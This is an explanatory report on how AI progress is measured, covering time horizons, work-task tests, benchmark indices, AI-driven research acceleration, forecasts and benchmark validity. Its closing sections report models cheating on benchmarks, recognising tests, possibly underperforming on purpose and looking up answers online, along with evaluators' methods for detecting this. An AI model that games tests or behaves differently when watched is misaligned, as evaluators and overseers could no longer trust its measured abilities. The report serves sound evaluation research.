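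Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The time people spent reading instructions might explain some of this.

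*How to game the METR plot* raises a different objection, that the logistic curve almost guarantees a steady trend because a model that solves one more task will land near the line. This is a good reason not to be impressed by how straight the line looks, but it doesn't explain why the line rises, which depends on models solving more tasks.

The doubling time is the most dependable part of METR's work, at least for software tasks with checkable answers. The number of hours is a rough measure of difficulty, and a manager who reads it as hours of staff time saved will probably overestimate the savings.

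### What happens on real requests

Companies that build AI have begun to publish data on their own use of it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam's estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

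Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October. If it did, METR can't rely on its argument about a constant error, because the trend on real requests would also be slower.

Naam's critics have raised weaknesses in the comparison. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from an index, not measured by METR. Some real requests are also impossible to carry out as written. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon would be very short even if it handled long tasks well. Measuring how often employees succeed on the same requests would show how much of the gap comes from the requests.

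### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Researchers can also compare AI with paid professionals directly. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in autumn 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. A task might call for a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

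The best model in OpenAI's original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. An 83% score means the judges preferred the professional's work in 17% of comparisons. It doesn't mean the model can do 83% of a job, because every task comes with its instructions and files ready, and the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants. The score also counts every loss equally, whether the model's care plan is slightly less clear than the professional's or could kill the patient.

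The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI on projects that freelancers had already completed for money. Its 240 projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animated videos and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

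The best agent in the original study, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Many failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open, videos far shorter than the client had asked for, and drawings of the same house that didn't match each other. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is now useful only as a starting point for comparison.

In the same autumn, the best systems matched or beat professionals on nearly half the tasks in GDPval but finished only one in 40 projects in the index. Much of the difference comes from the choice of work. GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models, while the index has many long projects that require visual judgment and several kinds of software. Neither includes physical work or measures how well a system deals with a client over several weeks. Anyone who quotes "the share of work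 AI can do" should name the collection of tasks, because a different collection could change the figure twentyfold.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group, avoided part of this problem by using tasks it needed to do anyway. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six recent models did on these tasks, graded by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

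The trial showed a difference between two models that are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, which is a combined score. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A funder would need to see both the average and the number of tasks that met the standard to avoid concluding that Fable 5.2 had achieved nothing or, possibly, that it could replace the analysts.

The failures resemble METR's findings about judgment. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt when they should have tried another, and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness is serious because it limits how well a model can improve its work by checking it, and how far a company can let one model supervise another.

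| Test | Work | Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | Wins or ties with a professional's work | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| Epoch AI's trial | Its own research and analysis | Meets its standard for employees | No task (six models, November 2026) |

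Epoch AI is one small organisation that studies AI, so its result may not hold for an insurance office. But other employers could easily copy the method. They would take a dozen recent jobs, give them to a model with the files an employee had, mix its output with employees' work, and have the usual manager grade everything without knowing the source. The grades would be more useful than any published score for deciding whether to use a system.

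### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research gets more attention than other kinds of work because, if AI speeds it up, better models will arrive sooner and may speed it up again. Measuring this effect requires access to a company that builds leading models. METR gained that access in 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

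The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which includes models the company hasn't released. METR estimates that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

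Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the doubling isn't real.

A company can also raise scores faster by hiring more people or buying more chips, so a faster rise doesn't show that AI caused it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

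Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

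Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos models appeared, with no lasting change in speed. That argument is hard to defend once unreleased internal models are included. So a government that tracks only released products may not notice an acceleration until months after it starts.

### Why the estimates of speed-up differ

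Other figures for AI's effect on research are higher, mostly because they count something else.

| What was compared | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Code per Anthropic developer, before and after coding agents | 8 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their output with Mythos Preview | 4 (median) |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index, before and after October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Human hours on one research task, with an older and a newer model | 1.8 |

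According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the staff estimate, from a survey of 130 employees, is also somewhat high. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding it back. If a researcher spends half of each week writing code and AI makes that part eight times faster, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8, or 56% of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa uses a standard economic model instead and argues that an eightfold increase in code implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. The two calculations differ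 in how far they assume people can shift their work toward tasks that AI has made faster.

Random assignment gives more trustworthy evidence than surveys. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one well-defined task, and because both groups used AI, it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. Unlike a benchmark score, though, it shows that the newer model saved skilled people time on this kind of task.

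### The case for watching this marker above all others

Mowshowitz calls the speed of AI research "one of the most important questions in the world". Most markers describe what systems can do at one moment, but this one affects how quickly all the others will change. Chan and colleagues describe how AI systems could find improvements that produce more capable systems, which then find further improvements. A company with enough chips can run many copies day and night. Companies' safety frameworks include thresholds for automated AI research for the same reason.

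The loop won't necessarily make progress faster and faster. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI has to add more and more research effort just to keep progress steady. Experiments also need computing power, so an AI that thinks of ten times as many experiments can't run them all without more chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In a separate assessment, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, although the model was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

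The main gap in the evidence is its reliance on those checkable tasks. Epoch AI also found faster progress on several measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. An index built from checkable tasks could rise twice as fast as before while models' research judgment improved no faster. METR's own tests of judgment suggest this is a real possibility.

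The marker also does not measure breadth. A system that doubled the speed of AI research might be unable to look after a child or fix a roof. It could then fall short of a definition of AGI that requires human breadth, even if it mattered more than almost any other technology. A government that cares mainly about how much warning it will get should still watch this marker closely, but judging a claim about AGI also requires the ability profiles and the work tests.

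A faster pace of research also doesn't show whether people still understand and control it. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this too, with measures such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how many of its errors get past human reviewers. Companies would have to supply most of this data, perhaps confidentially. Outsiders could begin with staff numbers and how computing power is divided, which they can estimate from public sources.

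## Turning scores into a distance or a date

GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten-ability scale where 100% means AGI. This would mean developers had done 57% of the work only if every point took the same amount of work. Ten of the missing points were for storing long-term memories. A single invention might earn all ten within a year, or memory might be the last problem anyone solves, and the score would be 57% in either case.

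### The last ten points

A hypothetical maths exam has 100 questions of three kinds. The last column shows how long developers will need to build a system that can answer each kind. They couldn't know these times in advance.

| Questions | Kind | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Arithmetic | 1 month |
| 40 | University exercises | 11 months |
| 10 | Research problems | 48 months |

A system that scores 50% is one month into a 60-month project, and one that scores 90% is 12 months in. The last ten points take the remaining four years, though a funder who saw the score climb to 90% in the first year would expect them to take about six weeks.

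The exam still puts systems in the right order. A scale that gives only an order is *ordinal*, like finishing positions in a race, which don't show whether second place was a second or an hour behind the winner. On an *interval* scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. Statements like "twice as much" or "57% of the way" need both equal intervals and a true zero, and most test scores give only an order.

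Percentages are especially misleading near 0% and 100%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of forecasts, Todd (2026) admits to having overlooked this. A benchmark rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. The first roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, from 1:49 to 1:24, and the second slightly more than doubles them. By the same reasoning, a rise from 96% to 98% is as large as one from 2% to 4%, because it halves the errors.

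### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark can track progress only from when models start to score above chance until they saturate it. To track progress for longer, researchers have to combine several benchmarks. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes.

The ECI uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each test is at the same time. Each model has an ability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

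score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50% if the curve runs from 0% to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that difficulty is the midpoint of the curve, so it corresponds to a different score when the curve has a different range. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so the midpoint is 62.5%.

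Here is an example with two models and two tests, all with a slope of 1.

| | Easy test (*D* = 0) | Hard test (*D* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (*C* = 1) | 73% | 12% |
| Newer model (*C* = 3) | 95% | 50% |

The newer model leads by 22 points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one, but both gaps come from the same difference of two units in ability.

The method is most useful when models have taken different tests. Suppose the older model took only the easy test and scored 73%, while the newer one took only the hard test and scored 50%. The 73% puts the older model one unit above the easy test, and the 50% puts the newer model level with the hard test. If the scores of other models that took both tests place the hard test three units above the easy one, then the newer model is two units ahead, despite its lower score. In practice, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties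 and slopes that best reproduce all the scores.

In this example, an increase of one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The published index stretches and shifts the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Epoch AI could equally well have set the two scores at 0 and 1, so scores of 130 and 150 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better. The scale has no score for AGI. To find one, researchers would need to give the same tests to the people specified in a target definition of AGI, and even then the score would cover only the abilities the tests measure.

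### How far to trust the gaps

Treating the ECI as an interval scale assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A slightly different curve could fit the scores about as well and keep nearly the same ranking, but would make some gaps larger and others smaller. The ranking is therefore more dependable than a claim that one release was twice as big an advance as another.

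The data are also uneven. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath, but takes results for others, such as MMLU, from outside sources. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's shorter account of the same work, notes that these sources generally don't use the same harness for every model. It also calls the work "just an early attempt" at stitching benchmarks together.

Epoch AI has since switched the ECI to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets readers compare two AI models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the results depend on what value analysts substitute for a perfect score. They have to substitute something slightly lower because, with a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a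 model 4.6 units above a test and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above, but 100% would put it infinitely far above. This sensitivity will probably grow, since the strongest models get perfect scores most often.

METR's November 2026 update includes an index called the MCI. The update concentrates on skills relevant to AI research, whereas the ECI combines benchmarks from many subjects, so a model that is good at everything except AI research could rank higher on the ECI than on the MCI. Newsroom America notes that the update adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than the original ones. An item response index suits such tasks because it can estimate their difficulty from the models' results alone, without timing people on month-long tasks, but the resulting score has no everyday unit.

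### Hours or doublings?

METR's time horizon is measured in everyday units of time. It uses much the same mathematics as the ECI but, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, ties ability to how long a task takes a person. The ECI gives up that link to combine many benchmarks. But an extra hour of horizon needn't represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

It makes more sense to measure growth in a model's time horizon in doublings than in hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12, which is an increase of about one and a quarter doublings. If ability rose in proportion to hours, it would have grown more in those two and a half months than in the entire previous history of AI.

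Doublings in task length aren't perfectly equal steps in difficulty either, because 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, Nguyen and Fithian found that each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty. This supports counting doublings from hours to days, but nobody knows whether the pattern continues for tasks that take a month.

The two measures also look more different on a graph than they are, mostly because of the choice of scale. The ECI rises in a fairly straight line, while the time horizon in hours curves sharply upward, which can make progress look steady on one graph and explosive on the other. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the logarithm of the time horizon was highly correlated with the ECI until METR's original tasks became saturated.

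### From 27 hours to a working month

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point, an end point and a speed. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate,

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings. At that rate, models would reach a one-month horizon about 9.5 months later, in September 2027.

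That date depends heavily on the assumptions. The rows for higher success rates use the average slope of METR's original tasks. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours.

| Change to the assumptions | Doublings needed | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 2.6 | 18 | June 2028 |
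| 80% success | 4.9 | 18 | May 2028 |
| 99% success | 10.3 | 37 | December 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | October 2028 |
| All of the slower choices: 7 months, 99%, a working year | 13.9 | 97 | December 2034 |

Seven months was METR's original estimate, so it isn't an absurd choice. Developers have recently gained a lot by scaling up reinforcement learning, in which models practise on tasks and learn from their successes. Progress could slow when further scaling becomes too expensive.

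Requiring 99% success instead of 50% adds more than seven doublings to the distance. The date estimated for 50% success may be good enough for an employer who can check the work cheaply, but it is far too early for one who can't.

The starting point is uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler thought the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by about four months in either direction. Using real requests would move it more, because Naam's comparison implies an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. A working month is 9.7 doublings from there. That would take 35 months if the horizon on real requests doubled as fast as METR's does, and longer if it grows more slowly, as Naam thinks.

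These dates are for month-long software tasks, not for AGI. A system could do those tasks without meeting any target definition that requires broad human ability. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their own successors) may be less than a year away. The arithmetic doesn't support this claim, because nobody has established what value on any of these scales corresponds to recursive self-improvement, so nobody can check how many doublings it would take.

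### When the line bends

A constant doubling time is an assumption, and a small change to it can greatly alter a forecast three years out. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The forecast date for a working month, about ten months away, comes forward by only about three weeks. But all the doublings together take at most 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon by November 2029. Mathematicians call a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date *hyperbolic*.

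Another, less mathematical reason to expect the trend to break is that, as Cotra points out, very few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a bug can be hour-long. A person fixing a bug has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a team can divide a month-long project into pieces and write down how they fit together. If AI agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the rest. Together they could keep making progress on a project of any size, and the horizon would jump instead of continuing to double.

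Cotra thinks dividing a long project into pieces for AI agents probably won't fully work. Teams benefit from members who understand the whole project, and dividing a six-month project clearly enough for people without that understanding might take two months. But AI agents cost little to run and are patient, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than human teams do. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring such projects by the time a large human team would need. On that measure, a month-long job for one person might count as a week, and the projected date for reaching it would change again.

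### Has progress sped up?

Whether progress seems to be speeding up depends partly on the scale. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate gains more hours every month, so progress measured in hours always seems to be speeding up. Epoch AI avoided this in an April 2026 analysis by using the logarithm of the horizon, which rises in a straight line when the doubling time is constant.

The researchers compared four measures: the ECI, the horizon, an index of maths tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. They fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbolic one, to the early data for each measure. Then they checked how well each curve predicted results over the next six months, added another data point, and repeated the test. This is a better check than fitting a curve to all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict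 badly.

On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for the others. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in 2024 and have since improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't establish a precise rate or rule out another change in the trend.

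WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

The agreement between the other three indices is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend heavily on maths and programming. Many of the harder tests in these fields also date from about the time reasoning models appeared. If those tests suited the new models especially well, the indices would show a bigger acceleration than a broader set of tests would. There is good evidence that models began improving faster at maths and programming in 2024, but much weaker evidence that AI ability as a whole did.

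METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. That would be a further acceleration, though the finding relies on the same kind of index. Hardly any records outside maths and programming are long enough to test. Models did poorly on METR's new tests of judgment in November 2026, but a single set of results can't show how fast the models are improving.

### How recent forecasts have fared

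Forecasts of specific results avoid some of these problems, because anyone can check whether a model reached a stated score by a stated date. Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
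| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| $90 billion in combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

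The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, was wrong by 28 years. Given who responded, ignorance of the field doesn't explain the error. Todd, who follows AI closely, had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Todd found that their statements predicted progress well if you read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". That is surprising, since the leaders have an interest in promising rapid progress.

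Todd's explanation is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. One change in the trend therefore made dozens of forecasts wrong at once. Because these errors aren't independent, their number doesn't prove that forecasters will always underestimate progress. If progress returned to a seven-month doubling time, people who had raised their forecasts because of 2026 would overestimate it.

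Most of the large misses were about maths, programming and revenue. Forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even be too high.

The same forecast can also look good on one marker and bad on another. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that describes a very fast route to AGI, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year by then. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario overall. But Naam calculates that the scenario implies AI that can complete tasks, with 80% success, more than 110 times as long as the systems inside OpenAI and Google can. So far, the scenario would have helped a government plan for growth in the AI industry, but not predict how much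 work people could hand over to AI without checking it.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly a careful estimate can seem out of date. On 14 January, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case progress had sped up. Then METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

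METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast than to the March one. METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so this doesn't show that January's reasoning was better, but it does show how much the measured time horizon depends on the choice of tasks. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every seven or eight months, half the speed that Kinniment and colleagues estimate. Either the 12-hour figure was too high, which its very wide confidence interval allows, or the original and enlarged sets of tasks give different results for the same model. Anyone who forecasts a time horizon should therefore name the task collection and the success rate as well as the date, so that others can check the forecast.

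## Checking that a marker still measures what it claims

Anyone who extends a trend in test scores assumes that the test measured the same thing throughout. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, believes current ones are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). It makes sense to check for memorised answers first, because a score that depends on them isn't worth analysing further.

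### Memorised answers

Contamination often happens by accident. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, consists of 500 problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 public software projects. A model has to repair the code, and hidden tests check its work. Many AI developers train models on public code, so their training data may include the programmers' fixes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for such memorization. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized content. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5 had the answers and its prompts could have contained hints, so OpenAI used another model to check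 the strongest cases for them.

A model that recites a fix must have seen it before, but this doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is about six percentage points on a 500-problem test. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly when the project had added it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

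A better way to estimate the effect of contamination is to compare scores on public questions with scores on new ones, or on the same questions with different wording, names and numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites such a comparison for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores dropped significantly on new questions, probably because of contamination.

The fresh questions might also be harder. Testers can check this by including an older model whose training ended before the public questions came out. Suppose the older model scores 60% on the public questions and 58% on the fresh ones, while a newer model scores 85% and 70%. Difficulty explains about two points of the newer model's 15-point drop, and contamination may explain the other 13.

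Test makers can reduce the risk of their questions ending up in training data by adding a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove test files. Epoch AI also makes visitors prove they are human before reading its logs of test runs. Neither measure helps once someone has copied the questions elsewhere.

### Training to the test

A developer can also inflate a score without seeing any of the questions. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Bean and colleagues explain that researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, so their techniques gradually become specialised for it. The extreme case is "benchmaxxing", in which developers pursue high scores while their models lag at the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

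METR's original time horizon was easy to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it relied on only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and that descriptions of METR's tasks were public. A developer could have trained a model on similar contests and lengthened its horizon without making it better at other long tasks, though this doesn't show that anyone did.

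Evaluators can detect training to the test by comparing a model's gains on a marker with its gains on tests of the same ability that developers had no reason to target. If a model improves from 40% to 80% on a famous coding test but only from 40% to 50% on an obscure one, most of the first gain probably doesn't carry over to other coding tests.

Epoch AI, for example, found that progress sped up on maths and programming measures but not on WeirdML V2, which developers had probably not targeted. Other comparisons suggest that at least some progress carries over to less familiar tasks. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on. On MirrorCode, a test of building large programs from scratch, models do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones.

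Developers can also distort comparisons by choosing which results to publish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites 2025 research showing that selective reporting distorted rankings on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has an independent random error of about two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. Developers should therefore report how many versions they tested.

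### Harness and effort

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending mainly on its harness, so a difference between two published scores may come from the setup rather than the models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in September 2026 when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. The published scores placed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at multi-step coding with tools, and Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie didn't accept that ranking, because developers often publish very little about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling behind their scores.

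The best remedy is to run every model under the same few settings, changing one at a time, and report the range of scores. If model A scores between 52% and 74% and model B between 58% and 66%, neither is better under every setting. A buyer needs to know which setting is closest to the product being sold.

Changes in setup don't always matter this much. When METR adopted new testing software in January 2026, it retested earlier models and found that the software explained only a small share of the changes in time horizons. Most of the changes came from the new tasks and random variation. METR could separate these causes only because it had retested the models.

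### Faulty questions and graders

Even careful reviewers miss faults in benchmark problems. Three software engineers had independently checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

| Fault | Share of audited problems |
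|---|---|
| Tests insisted on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests checked for features the description didn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention. A model could write a good solution and still fail because it used a different name.

OpenAI had selected problems that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole test. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so the room for real improvement may have been about three points rather than 19.

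Reviewers who check only failures will miss wrong answers that the grader accepted, so they need to check a sample of passes too. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. If reviewers check only 50 randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong, as many as 6% of all passes could still be faulty.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, checks for leaked answers, and any hidden requirements in the grading. It would also include a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions, so readers could see whether the ranking changes without the faulty ones.

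### Models that recognise a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might be more careful than it would be in ordinary use, or hide an ability by doing worse on purpose. Possible signs are comments about testing in the model's reasoning, or a difference between its behaviour in tests and in everyday work.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also had OpenAI complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But reviewing the reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and METR had to rely partly on what OpenAI told it. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable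 work.

Web access adds another risk, because a model that recognises a test could search for the answers. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast episode about cheating on benchmarks, lists an Anthropic investigation of test awareness and contamination in BrowseComp, a test of web research. Evaluators can block sites that discuss a test, make tasks look more like real requests, and compare test results with records of ordinary use.

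### When to retire a test

Even if a test is clean and the models take it normally, it may be so easy that it doesn't separate the best models, or it may measure the wrong thing.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they studied were saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score anyone can expect. If the leaders are tied well below that score, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may score clearly higher.

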